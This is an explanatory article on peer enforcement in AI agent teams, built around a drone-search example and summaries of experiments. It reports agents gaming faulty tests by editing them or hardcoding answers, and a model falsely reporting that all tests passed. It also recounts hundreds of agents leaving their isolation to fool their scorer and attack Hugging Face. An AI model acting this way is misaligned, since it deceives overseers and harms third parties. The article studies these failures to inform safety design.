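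The drones already have written rules, so they don't need to vote on the airport boundary. But they may disagree about when to enforce a rule, and they could settle that before launch.

### Giving one member the job

A group can also avoid arguments about who should bear the burden of enforcement by making it one member's job. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested this in a five-player public goods game. A manager saw everyone's contributions and could punish or reward the others at its own expense.

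Without a manager or any communication, agents running on xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases, and those running on Alibaba's Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok always contributed something, and Qwen did so in 56% to 76% of cases, depending on how the group chose the manager. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to enforcement.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the groups with a manager could also talk to one another. In a separate experiment without a manager, communication alone raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so most of the improvement may have come from talking. The results also vary a lot between experiments, and each setup had only five trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of cases in one experiment and 55.5% in another with apparently identical conditions.

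Peers had some success in keeping others contributing without any power to punish. Four agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept one Qwen agent contributing for almost all of a 20-round game. But in mixed groups with both Qwen and Grok agents, the Qwen and Grok agents drifted towards contributing nothing by the end.

Only two of the six models, Claude and Qwen, privately offered favours in exchange for votes when the manager was unpaid, but five did when the job paid 5 tokens a round. A salary covers the cost of enforcement, but it also gives agents a reason to compete for the job, whether or not they would do it well.

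### When the goal really is shared

In these games, each player keeps its own tokens. Seyedin and colleagues even told each agent to maximise its own earnings. The drones share the goal of a successful search, so they may seem not to face this problem.

A truly shared goal removes second-order free riding. If B cares only about the team's total, a token has the same value to B whether B or C spends it, so B has no reason to wait for C to spend one. The drones should send whichever of them can deal with D while disrupting the search least.

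A shared goal also makes punishment less attractive. In the four-player game, the team loses 12 tokens each round that D withholds. It loses 16 when B punishes D, because B spends 4 and D loses 12. A team that cares only about its total should therefore punish D only if this restores D's contributions for at least two rounds. Sending D a message would be better if it worked as well. And if D shares the goal too, it isn't withholding for selfish gain, so punishment has no such motive to deter.

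Designers can accidentally undo a shared goal by scoring each drone on the survivors it finds. B then loses points whenever it stops searching to check on D, which brings back the incentives of the public goods game. Scoring the whole team avoids this, but a drone that learns from the team's score may struggle to tell how much its own monitoring contributed.

Telling LLM agents that they are teammates may not be enough to give them a shared goal. Teo gave some agents neutral instructions and told others that they were teammates working together, and found no significant overall difference in contributions. The agents received individual payoffs, so this doesn't show how they would behave with a team score. It does suggest that designers should test for a shared goal instead of assuming that the prompt creates one.

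Enforcement takes effort even when members share a goal. B can't easily judge whether following D is worth leaving its own sector if it doesn't know what A and C are doing. Suppose all three have lost contact, and each goes after D with a probability of one half. The chance that nobody goes is one in eight, and the chance that at least two go is one in two. Either can happen without any drone being selfish. A rule agreed before launch can prevent both, such as "A checks D, B checks A, C checks B and D checks C, and if a checker doesn't answer, the next drone in order takes over."

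Enforcement is also risky for B, which may run down its battery or accuse an innocent teammate. If the team blames B for every false alarm, B learns to keep quiet even if it wants the search to succeed, because a drone with a poor rating gets less useful work. The team can reduce this risk by recording an honest question differently from a false accusation. It should also let B hand the case over when its battery falls to a set level, say 30%.

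A member can retaliate without holding a grudge. Suppose drone D's positioning sensor has failed, and D calculates that drone B is the one outside its sector. Each tells the other to turn back, and each may treat the other's refusal as further evidence of a violation. If both then stop relaying messages for each other, the team loses two honest members because of one faulty sensor. When two drones accuse each other, a third should compare their positions with its own observations before anyone imposes a sanction.

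Hiding who imposed a sanction would make revenge harder, but it can also hide the reason. In one version of the manager game, agents that lost tokens didn't learn who had punished them or why. Claude, Grok and GPT-4o broke their promises in 2.0% to 4.3% of cases when punishments were anonymous, and never when they were public. The differences are small and come from a few trials. For the drones, the reason matters more than the name. If D is told "Your position is 300 metres off, according to two cameras", it can look for the fault without knowing whose cameras they were.

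## What language-model teams do when a member goes wrong

If B explains how D is causing trouble, the explanation helps D and also lets A and C know what they have to work around. Heo and colleagues looked for such explanations in the chat of language-model teams. They put a bad teammate into their four-player kitchen, then recorded what the other three wrote and how many soups the team served.

### A bad cook in the kitchen

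Each game lasts three minutes, and the team makes onion-and-tomato soup. Player 1 fetches onions and Player 2 fetches tomatoes. Player 3 slices both and carries them to the pots, and Player 4 cooks and serves. All four agents run on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

Player 2 is always the culprit, with hidden instructions of one of three kinds:

- The Reneger agrees to a task in the chat and then does a different one.
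- The Misallocator does its own job but also takes over parts of its teammates' jobs, and occupies the stations they need.
- The Disruptor keeps its promises and its role, but puts ingredients down on random tables instead of taking them to the next station.

Each culprit misbehaved in about 30% of the relevant steps, so differences between the teams don't simply reflect how often Player 2 broke the rules. Some teams had no culprit. With three kitchen layouts, two levels of vigilance and 30 games for each combination, the experiment had 720 games. These are the results at the lower level of vigilance:

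| Player 2 | First sign that a teammate noticed a problem (of 250 actions) | Games where a teammate blamed Player 2 | Games where one message joined blame and diagnosis | Soups served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | – | – | – | 7.4 |
| Reneger | 47 | 90% | 61% | 6.0 |
| Misallocator | 42 | 88% | 54% | 6.3 |
| Disruptor | 77 | 97% | 31% | 4.7 |

The Disruptor did the most damage, and teammates took the longest to notice it. To catch a Reneger, a teammate only has to compare what Player 2 wrote with what it did next. Each of the Disruptor's moves looks harmless, and the harm appears several steps later, when Player 3 has nothing to slice. The delay was longer still in a small pilot that placed the Disruptor further down the line, where teammates took 138 actions to notice it in Player 3's position and 118 in Player 4's.

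The high rates of blame are weak evidence that the agents detected the culprit. When a program found a stall in the kitchen, it prompted an agent to speak, and the agent's instructions required it to address one player by name. Over a whole game, some agent would probably ask Player 2 to fix something even if Player 2 were innocent. Heo and colleagues coded the chat only in games with a culprit, so there is no rate from healthy teams for comparison.

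A message that combines blame with a diagnosis is less likely to be accidental. "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes" counts because it names a player and describes the problem. With a Disruptor, agents tended to repeat an order instead. In 64 of 90 games, they sent Player 2 the same request at least twice without adding any information. When they did describe the problem, they mentioned the missing slices but not the tomato that Player 2 had left on the wrong table.

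### Covering for the culprit

Player 2's hidden instructions overrode anything its teammates wrote, so a team could recover only by working around Player 2. In games with a Reneger, 48.3% of the corrections were messages in which the speaker changed its own plan, for example by taking over serving the soup.

Teams with a Reneger served soup measurably faster after noticing the problem. Teams with a Misallocator improved less reliably, and teams with a Disruptor showed no clear improvement. This makes sense because anyone nearby can see and do a job that the Reneger has neglected. When a Disruptor misplaces something, a teammate has to find it before carrying it back. With a Misallocator, stepping in can make the crowding worse, and agents did better by restating who was responsible for what.

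For the drones, covering for D protects only the mission's goal. A, B and C can search all of D's sector, but this doesn't stop D from flying into the airport zone.

Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on combining blame and diagnosis in one message. I think the evidence for this is suggestive at best, because it comes mainly from comparing three culprits that also differ in how much damage they do and how easily others can repair it. Comparing games with the same culprit doesn't settle the matter either. Reneger teams averaged 8.7 soups in the about 11 of 90 games where a message combined blame, diagnosis and an instruction, more than the healthy teams' 7.4. A bad teammate is unlikely to have helped, so these games were probably going well for some other reason.

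### What vigilance did to healthy teams

At the lower level of vigilance, agents pointed out bottlenecks and asked the relevant player to deal with them. At the higher level, their instructions told them to name the player responsible, describe the problem and give a corrective order, all in one message. Heo and colleagues give two sets of averages for the lower level, and don't explain why they differ:

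| Player 2 | Lower vigilance, in the comparison with higher vigilance | Lower vigilance, in the other results | Higher vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

The loss in healthy teams is large with either set, at 37.5% with the first and 32% with the second. In the chat logs, vigilant agents treated ordinary delays as somebody's failure. Each accusation interrupted both the agent who wrote it and the agent who had to stop and respond. At the lower level, many of these delays would have resolved on their own.

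The benefit is much less certain. Teams with a Disruptor made 2.1 more soups under higher vigilance in the first set of figures, but only 0.1 more in the second. The idea that the form of the message drives recovery is also weakened by the Reneger results, because agents told to write complete corrections did not do clearly better against the Reneger.

Even the more favourable figures would rarely justify the higher setting. If a share $p$ of games has a Disruptor and the rest have no culprit, higher vigilance pays only when:

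$$2.1\,p>3.0\,(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>0.59$$

A team would need to expect a saboteur in most of its games. With the second set of figures, the threshold is 96%. Violations are usually rare, which also makes most alarms false, so a team should accuse a member only when it has specific evidence.

### A peer that admits to cheating

The three honest cooks had no reason to copy Player 2, but an agent under pressure itself may benefit from following a bad example. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* tested this with 420 teams of three agents, each team running on one of seven models. Every agent had a short programming task with five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions asked for a function that recognises leap years, and the faulty test counted 1900 as one. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, either by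 editing the faulty test or by writing the wrong answer into its code for that one case.

The researchers added pressure by telling each agent that its three previous attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticised them. They also told it to work alone and not to discuss its task. In some teams, a scripted fourth member then posted one message in the team chat, writing that it had cheated and that everyone did so with such tests. In others, its one message was that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it posted nothing.

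The first column of figures shows the percentage of agents that opened the chat after the peer had posted. The others show the percentage that cheated.

| Model | Opened the chat | Cheated, honest peer | Cheated, silent peer | Cheated, cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3 | 45.0 | 78.3 | 98.3 |
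| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All | 79.2 | 55.7 | 62.9 | 66.2 |

The effect differed between models, which the averages don't show. The cheating peer added 14 cheats among 420 agents, and the honest peer prevented 30, 20 of them by DeepSeek agents. The peer could influence only agents that had not yet decided whether to cheat, and most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written in the faulty test's answer before the peer posted anything. To prevent cheating by such agents, a team therefore has to influence them before their first attempt.

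Some agents also repeated the peer's excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal or common practice after the cheating peer's message, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. Some claimed more than the message had. One Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although it had heard from only one teammate. This is a reason for the drones to respond openly to a bad example. If D cuts through the airport zone and mentions it on the radio, and A and B say nothing, C could conclude that the team allows it.

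The researchers told half the teams that a human auditor would read the chat. Cheating was somewhat lower in these teams: 62.4% instead of 70.0% with a cheating peer, 52.4% instead of 59.0% with an honest one, and 61.4% instead of 64.3% with a silent one. This comparison was exploratory, and the notice covered only the chat, not the code. The notice also raised the share of agents that broke the rule against discussing their tasks from 3.2% to 6.3%, which the researchers hadn't predicted. Most of these agents' posts pointed out the faulty test, so they may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to.

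Claude agents usually reported the peer's cheating, while agents on the other models rarely or never did. None of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had opened the message, so the results don't show whether they were willing to report. Most of the others had just done the same thing as the peer, so reporting it would have meant criticising their own behaviour. The experiment can't show whether they would have reported the peer if they hadn't cheated too.

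Hardly any agent confronted the cheating teammate directly. Of the 420 agents with such a teammate, 332 read its message, and two replied with disapproval. Both ran on Claude Opus and urged the teammate to tell its user. The Claude agents were thus more inclined to report a teammate to a superior than to correct it themselves.

### Refusing, reporting and repairing

The same models look better in other tests. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of 240 tasks in which a scripted teammate causes a problem. They tested 18 models and scored each only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a low score reflects poor teamwork and not a lack of skill.

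Three of the benchmark's eight categories directly concern misconduct. The "leading models" are two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google.

| Situation | Leading models | Lowest score of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate falsifies or hides a result and asks the agent to go along | 100% report it | 38% |
| A teammate keeps pushing for an unsafe shortcut | 93–98% resist | 56% |
| The agent takes over work in which a weaker model has cheated or written a false record | 64–98% put it right | 7% |

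DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 82% of the benchmark's reporting tests and Kimi K3 passed 94%, yet both were among the models that reported the cheating peer in at most 20% of cases in the other experiment. Two differences probably matter. In the benchmark, the teammate asks the agent to take part in the deception, so the agent has to respond. In the other experiment, the peer mentioned its own finished task in passing, and most DeepSeek and Kimi agents had cheated too. A high score on the reporting tests therefore doesn't show that a model will volunteer what it happens to learn about a peer.

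Agents are also worse at undoing misconduct than at refusing it. The leading models passed 97% of the tasks when they started the work themselves, but 81% when they took it over from an agent that had cheated. They failed 56 of 165 programming takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheating code was still in the final version. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 called the faulty test a typo, kept the line that gamed it and reported that all the tests passed.

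Showing the new agent exactly what its predecessor had changed clearly helped with only one kind of cheat. Edited tests survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but code written to satisfy a faulty test survived in 16 of 24, down from 22. This complicates taking over drone D's sector, because the drone that takes over also inherits D's map.

Agents often failed even after noticing a problem. In 45% of the 5,094 failed runs, the agent's messages showed that it had recognised the problem. Among the leading models, the share was 62%. Some of these agents objected to a shortcut but later agreed to it, and others described the inherited cheat but left it in place.

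The opposite happened when nobody had asked the agent to act, for example when a teammate was struggling or a job had no owner. In a closer study of six models, agents failed to notice the need in 88 of 91 failures, but acted in 73 of the 76 runs where they did notice. Three of the models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day and 72% on a busy one. Wu and colleagues weren't testing whether agents notice misconduct in these tasks, but peer enforcement similarly requires an agent to notice something outside its own work that is nobody's job. Assigning checks to one agent at a time, as the drones' rota does, should help.

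### When most of the team joins in

Each of these experiments had one member scripted to misbehave, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents went wrong together. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

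OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills by having each one break into a practice program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared part of OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, and they worked mostly on finding ways to fool the program that would score them. On 11 July, they began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, most commonly to learn how the scoring worked, according to a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026).

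METR doesn't fully account for the other 500, but of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack sped up, over 90% joined. Most of those 500 had therefore probably stopped running by then or arrived after the attack had died down, and shouldn't count as refusing. At least one agent stayed out because it judged the activity malicious.

The agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. According to METR, they took part because they believed it would help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". A researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This might have contributed, but the investigators did not examine it.

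The agents regulated one another. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan. They also assigned owners to some files, and only the owner could change them. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. After some agents had posted under other agents' names, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who they were.

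These rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. But the rules worked well enough to show that agents can invent a way to police each other, and follow it, without a designer's help. These agents used it to protect a project that their developer had never authorised.

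By the standards of joint intentions, these agents behaved rather like good teammates. They shared a goal and kept each other informed, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. A monitor that looked only for disagreement would have flagged the few that stayed out of the attack. Correction by peers didn't end the attack, which wound down after many runs ended at once on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

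Nobody assigned these agents to their peers at random, so this case is not a larger version of the peer deviance experiment, even though it involved hundreds of bad examples instead of one. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, so many might have made the same choice without any influence from others.

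The investigation also had limits. The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. There was far too much text for people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the agents doing the analysis made errors and may have presented the other agents' behaviour too charitably.

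### What carries over to deployed teams

The exact figures from the kitchen are unlikely to apply to other teams. Talking used up scarce time there because each game lasted only three minutes and the agents had to keep cooking while they chatted. A team that writes software over several days has time for far more questions. Four drones with limited batteries face time pressure more like the kitchen's, but even they can take ten seconds to ask D for its position.

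The order in which teams notice problems is more likely to hold. Teams took longest to detect the Disruptor, and it did the most damage, with each of the four other models that Heo and colleagues tried, including one from Google and one from Alibaba. This is because harm that builds up through individually innocent steps is hard to see from any single step, in cooking or in other tasks. For example, if a drone flew slightly too high over every part of its sector, its peers would do better to check a running total, such as usable images per square kilometre, than to wait for one suspicious manoeuvre.

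These tests also provide little evidence of how an agent at fault responds to correction. Player 2 could not change its actions, and the cheating peer posted only one fixed message. The benchmark's scripted teammates do yield to some replies, but only because the researchers scripted them to. A deployed agent that has made an honest mistake might correct itself when first questioned, and the kitchen test would then understate how useful peer correction is. The agent might instead argue, as the Misallocator did when it claimed to be helping, and real agents can produce more convincing excuses than that.

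The biggest difference is the number of culprits. When only one member is scripted to misbehave, the others form an honest majority, and their main difficulty is identifying the culprit. The incident at OpenAI suggests that this is the wrong case to prepare for when the members run on the same model and have the same incentive to misbehave. If the airport zone is the quickest way to all four sectors, A, B and C may be about to cross it too.

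Designers can test for this before launch. They can give every agent the same tempting shortcut, instead of giving one agent secret orders, and have two of them propose it with a plausible reason. They can then record whether any agent refuses, whether it tells the operator, and whether it still refuses after its teammates argue with it.

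## Whether peers, dedicated monitors or institutions should enforce

A team of peers has nobody to enforce a rule that every member has the same reason to break. A designer can instead assign enforcement to members that specialise in it, to shared institutions such as identity checks and signed records, or to software that makes the violation impossible.

| Arrangement | Information it uses | When it acts | Cost | How it fails |
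|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal peers | What members notice while doing their own work | At once, if somebody notices | Attention taken from the mission | Everyone leaves it to someone else, or all make the same mistake |
| Assigned enforcers | Close observation of members within range | At once, within that range | Members that do little other work | The violation happens out of range, or the enforcer itself goes wrong |
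| Shared institutions | Records from the whole team | Mostly afterwards | Delay on every message, and the upkeep of records | The harm comes first |
| Regimentation | The conditions that its designer modelled | Before the violation | Design work, and lost freedom in exceptional cases | The situation or the sensor reading isn't what the designer assumed |

A team can combine these arrangements, and since they fail in different ways, it usually should.

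### Equal peers

Peers are already present. If D turns towards the airport while the operator's link is down, B can respond within seconds, and the team needs no extra drone. Peers also know the work, so they can often recognise a sensible detour. If the team loses one member, the others can still watch each other.

Sometimes a team of peers needs only better instructions. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied AI agents that each served a different person but drew on a shared resource. In one setting, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Agents running Claude Opus 5 booked the urgent patient and rebooked the patient they displaced in 70.5% of cases. With three extra instructions, such as not to send urgent patients to a waiting list, they succeeded in 95.3%. A coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, succeeded in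 84.3%, though it didn't have the extra instructions.

Written rules helped less when the agents of 4, 8 or 16 people put together a shared food order or trip booking. One person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Some teams had house rules, which told agents not to check out until everyone had something in the order, and not to change another person's items without a message from that person's agent. The table shows how often the final order or booking honoured the request:

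| Model | Peers | Peers with house rules | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 58% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% | 61% | 75% |

Agents often broke the rules they had just read. With the house rules in place, 73% of Opus runs and 58% of Sonnet runs still included an edit that went against the request. More than 90% of such edits to someone else's items came before any message from that person's agent.

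These results show that writing a rule down is a poor substitute for enforcing it, but they are weak evidence against peer enforcement, because nobody enforced the house rules. The agents also had no shared goal. The coordinator didn't police anyone but avoided the problem by doing all the work itself, which the drones' operator can't do over an unreliable link.

Results from a third setting are more worrying for peer enforcement. Agents shared a limited budget for running their users' computing jobs, and many never did anything. Among agents on Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents in large teams that don't run their own users' jobs are unlikely to volunteer to check on others.

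### Members assigned to enforce

An assigned enforcer can't assume that checking is somebody else's job. It can watch continuously, and a designer can give it a different model and different sensors from the members it watches. In the computing experiment, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own, and the Claude teams did better at every team size. The lead set priorities and didn't punish anyone, but the result suggests that making one member responsible for the whole team helps.

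Tamang and Bora (2025), in *Enforcement Agents*, tested assigned enforcers in a two-dimensional drone simulation. Six drones protected a small zone from enemies, and one of them secretly let enemies pass. An enforcer looked for a drone that had an enemy nearby and did nothing about it, and then switched that drone back to normal behaviour. The defence succeeded if no enemy reached the zone within 1,200 time steps. Each arrangement had 30 runs, and the run-by-run log gives these results:

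| Enforcers | Runs where an enforcer corrected the malicious drone | Successful defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 1 |
| Two | 19 | 8 |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of 7.4% with one enforcer, but one success in 30 is 3.3%. That is too close to zero to show that a single enforcer helped. Two enforcers clearly helped, with a success rate of 26.7%. Range may explain much of the difference. If the simulation's detection radius of 10 units applies to enforcers, each one covers about 2% of the 120-by-120 map at any moment.

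With two enforcers, the defence still failed in 11 of the 19 runs where they corrected the malicious drone. The correction may have come too late, or six honest drones may be unable to hold the zone anyway. Tamang and Bora ran no games without a malicious drone, so the results can't separate these explanations. They also don't report how often enforcers suspected an honest drone, although they acknowledge that the method has difficulty telling passivity from misconduct.

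The simulated enforcers can change another drone's behaviour directly, which A, B and C cannot do. If A could do this, an attacker who took over A would control the whole team. It would be safer to let an enforcer order a drone to hover or go home, but not rewrite its goals, and to have another member check the enforcer.

One full-time enforcer would take up a quarter of the four-drone valley team but only 2.5% of a team of 40. For the valley team, the rota in which each drone checks one other is probably a better use of its drones.

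### Shared institutions

Some misconduct is invisible to any single member. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents schedule meetings for a professor and students. In one test, five students' agents each asked the professor's agent about a different weekday. Each request looked harmless, but someone who combined the answers could work out the professor's schedule for the week. An enforcer would need to see all five conversations to notice this.

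Agents also believed claims they could have checked. In another test, one agent falsely told another that an appointment had been cancelled, to free the time for its own meeting. When both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the trick always worked. When one of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8, it worked in 20% to 30% of runs, though the researchers had developed the trick on GPT-5.4.

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software that sits between each agent and the others. It has five layers, which for the drones might work like this:

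1. **Identity.** Each drone signs its messages, so an attacker without D's key can't pose as D.
2. **Reliable, ordered messages.** Every drone receives the same messages in the same order.
3. **Personal firewalls.** Before B acts on a message, its firewall checks the format and whether the sender has the authority to send it. If only the operator may announce that the airport has closed, B rejects the same announcement from D.
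4. **Shared norms.** The team agrees who may speak when and about what, and how many members must approve a decision such as reassigning a sector.
5. **Institutions.** Each drone keeps a signed record of its conversations that nobody can alter unnoticed. Investigators can examine the records later and revoke a drone's access.

The last layer would fix a weakness of ostracism by peers, where one lenient neighbour can keep an excluded member connected. Once the operator revokes D's access, every drone's firewall blocks D's messages, without the drone having to decide anything. The records would also help settle whether D announced it was leaving its sector, at least if another drone received the message.

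Institutions can also include a rule for members that ignore the first sanction. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a passenger who boards a train without a ticket. One rule requires the passenger to pay a fine, and another has the guard remove a passenger who refuses to pay. The drones' rules could similarly specify what happens if D ignores an order to hover.

The main drawback of institutions is speed. Chugh and colleagues add firewalls because institutions act only after harm may have occurred. Firewalls that use a language model delay every message, and drones that have to wait for a turn to speak lose more time. The harness is also untested, since the experiments only show what goes wrong without it.

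### Guards that block the next move

Regimentation can stop D in time because it acts before the violation. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) describes regimentation as a *guard*, a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the states the system may enter next.

Let $R$ be the set of possible moves between states, $h$ the history so far and $s$ the current state. For a rule that forbids certain states, the guard is:

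$$G(h)=\{\,s' : (s,s')\in R \ \text{ and } \ s'\notin V^{+}\,\}$$

The set $V^{+}$ contains the forbidden states and every state from which all paths lead to a forbidden one. For example, suppose D has 27% of its battery left and plans to photograph a distant corner of its sector. It would arrive with 22%, above the 20% limit. But the flight home takes another 10%, and hovering drains the battery too, so D would then be certain to break the limit. The guard therefore has to refuse the flight to the corner.

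A guard can find such traps by looking several moves ahead. Alternatively, the designer can work out $V^{+}$ before launch, and the guard then needs to check only the next state. Alechina and colleagues prove that, for rules of this kind, the guard blocks every violation and allows all lawful behaviour.

No guard can enforce an obligation without a deadline and still permit every lawful delay. If the rule is only that D must search sector 4 at some point, D never breaks it at any particular moment, because it could still search later. To stop D from putting the search off forever, the guard has to make it search sooner than the rule requires. A deadline of 20 minutes removes the problem.

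The proofs assume that the guard has a complete model of what the system can do and observes past events perfectly. Real drones meet neither condition. If D's positioning is off by two kilometres, the guard will let it fly into the real airport zone. The guard also can't stop wind from blowing D into the zone, because it can only refuse D's commands.

In *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026), each of ten simulated drones carries its own copy of the program that decides which moves are allowed, so the program doesn't depend on a radio link. When a fault throws one drone off course, the system recalculates that drone's permitted moves from an estimate of where it ended up, so a bad estimate could produce the wrong limits.

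It might seem that guards are useless for LLM agents, because nobody can model everything such an agent might do. But a guard can often rely on a simple fact about the platform. In the food orders and trip bookings, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that checked out, but that agent often checked out before the message appeared in the text it could see. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a guard that blocked checkout while the agent had unread messages:

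| Share of failed cases that honoured the request when rerun | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only one chosen agent may check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Here a small technical restriction worked much better than putting one agent in charge. The restriction ensured that the agent had the information but still let it decide.

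More ambitious guards for AI agents check an agent's whole sequence of actions. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes one such approach, "Policies on Paths", in which each policy is a function of the record of an agent's actions. The paper also argues that, beyond a certain threshold, rules that apply to each agent separately can't keep a group accountable. The drone example suggests why. If every drone makes a permitted trip to recharge at the same time, none are searching, but a guard that checks each drone separately finds no violation.

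Guards also make no exceptions, which *Governing Governance* counts as a drawback of regimentation. If D sees a survivor just inside the airport zone, its guard will stop it at the boundary even when the airport is empty. The designer can let the operator lift the guard for one flight, but that again requires a working link. Guards therefore work best for constraints with clear boundaries, where wrongly allowing entry would do much more harm than wrongly refusing it.

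### When the whole group is wrong

The most serious objection to peer enforcement is that it may make a bad team worse:

1. Peers enforce the standard that the group accepts, which may differ from the one its designers wrote.
2. The group can accept a bad standard, or its members can share a flaw.
3. A member that keeps to the proper standard then looks like the one breaking the rules.
4. The others therefore punish the member that objects, and their enforcement protects the misconduct.

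The first premise has some support. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned to enforce whatever their group happened to punish early on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used their own rules to protect an unauthorised project.

The second premise is plausible because models make correlated errors, which make a lone objector more likely to be right. Suppose each drone has a 2% chance of being wrong about whether the airport is open, and the errors are independent. When D disagrees with all three others, it is right only about once in 2,400 cases. If there is also a 1% chance that A, B and C all receive the same false message and D doesn't, D is right in about 34% of such disagreements, so a team that always overruled or expelled the lone objector would be wrong about a third of the time.

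The third premise follows if the group judges conduct only by comparing members with one another.

The fourth is the least certain. There seem to be no direct measurements of how LLM agents treat a teammate that objects to misconduct. The closest evidence is that some of the models in Teo's experiment punished high contributors more than low ones, but those players hadn't objected to anything. Instead of punishing an objector, a group could also ignore it or listen to it.

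One reply is to have constraints that the team can't amend. A, B and C may agree to change how they divide the sectors, but they can't vote to move the airport boundary, because a guard outside their control enforces it. The guard stops the team from weakening the rule, but it doesn't help if the designer wrote the rule badly. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervising system that records when agents obey or break each norm and revises norms that don't serve the system's objectives. That could work for minor norms, such as how far a drone may drift. It would be dangerous for the airport rule, because the system might drop the rule if the search went faster without it. A person should have to approve any change to that rule. Chugh and colleagues leave open who should set the policies in their harness, so building an institution doesn't settle who should write its rules.

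Another reply is to make the members more diverse, especially in the evidence they use, so that they are less likely to share a flaw. But diversity doesn't help if the majority outvotes the member that is right. The team could let any one member pause an action that can't be undone, such as entering the airport zone, but require more agreement to start one. A hostile D could abuse this by objecting to everything, so each pause should be short and trigger a report to the operator.

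The third reply is a reporting line to humans, which lets an objector appeal to someone outside the group. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) describes a system that alerts a robot's managing program, and possibly the human user, when the robot violates a constraint of its plan, for example by losing the target it should be tracking. The system first gives the robot an adjustable amount of time to find the target again, which spares people needless alerts.

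This protects an objector only if its peers cannot block its channel to the operator. If D can reach the operator only through A, A can silence D. D should have its own channel, and if the team expels D, D should lose access to the team's plans but keep that channel. When the radio is down, D can store a signed record and send it later, although that helps only after the event.

A reporting line is of little use if every member shares the flaw, because nobody will report it. The airport guard would still work, but only against violations that someone foresaw. If nobody foresaw the shared flaw, the operator has to inspect the team's work without waiting for a report.

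### What enforcement does to human teammates

When a team includes people, enforcement can also change how they talk to each other. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company. The teams had added an AI agent to their group chats, where it scheduled meetings and filed software bugs. It also commented on how people communicated, sometimes in private messages.

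Several people were shocked when the agent messaged someone about their tone. It once took a sarcastic joke seriously and objected to the language. One participant felt the "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints, and another compared it to "big brother". Some moved to private chats without the agent to discuss sensitive matters such as hiring, or to have a space of their own.

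The agent also mistook lively debate for conflict. When colleagues were exchanging ideas, it proposed a meeting to resolve their differences. None of them wanted the meeting, so they had to turn it down.

Other participants welcomed some of its interventions. One approved when it asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to continue in a side thread. Another wanted an agent that would challenge people instead of deferring to them. A manager thought an agent could usefully point out a manager's bad behaviour when no colleague dared to.

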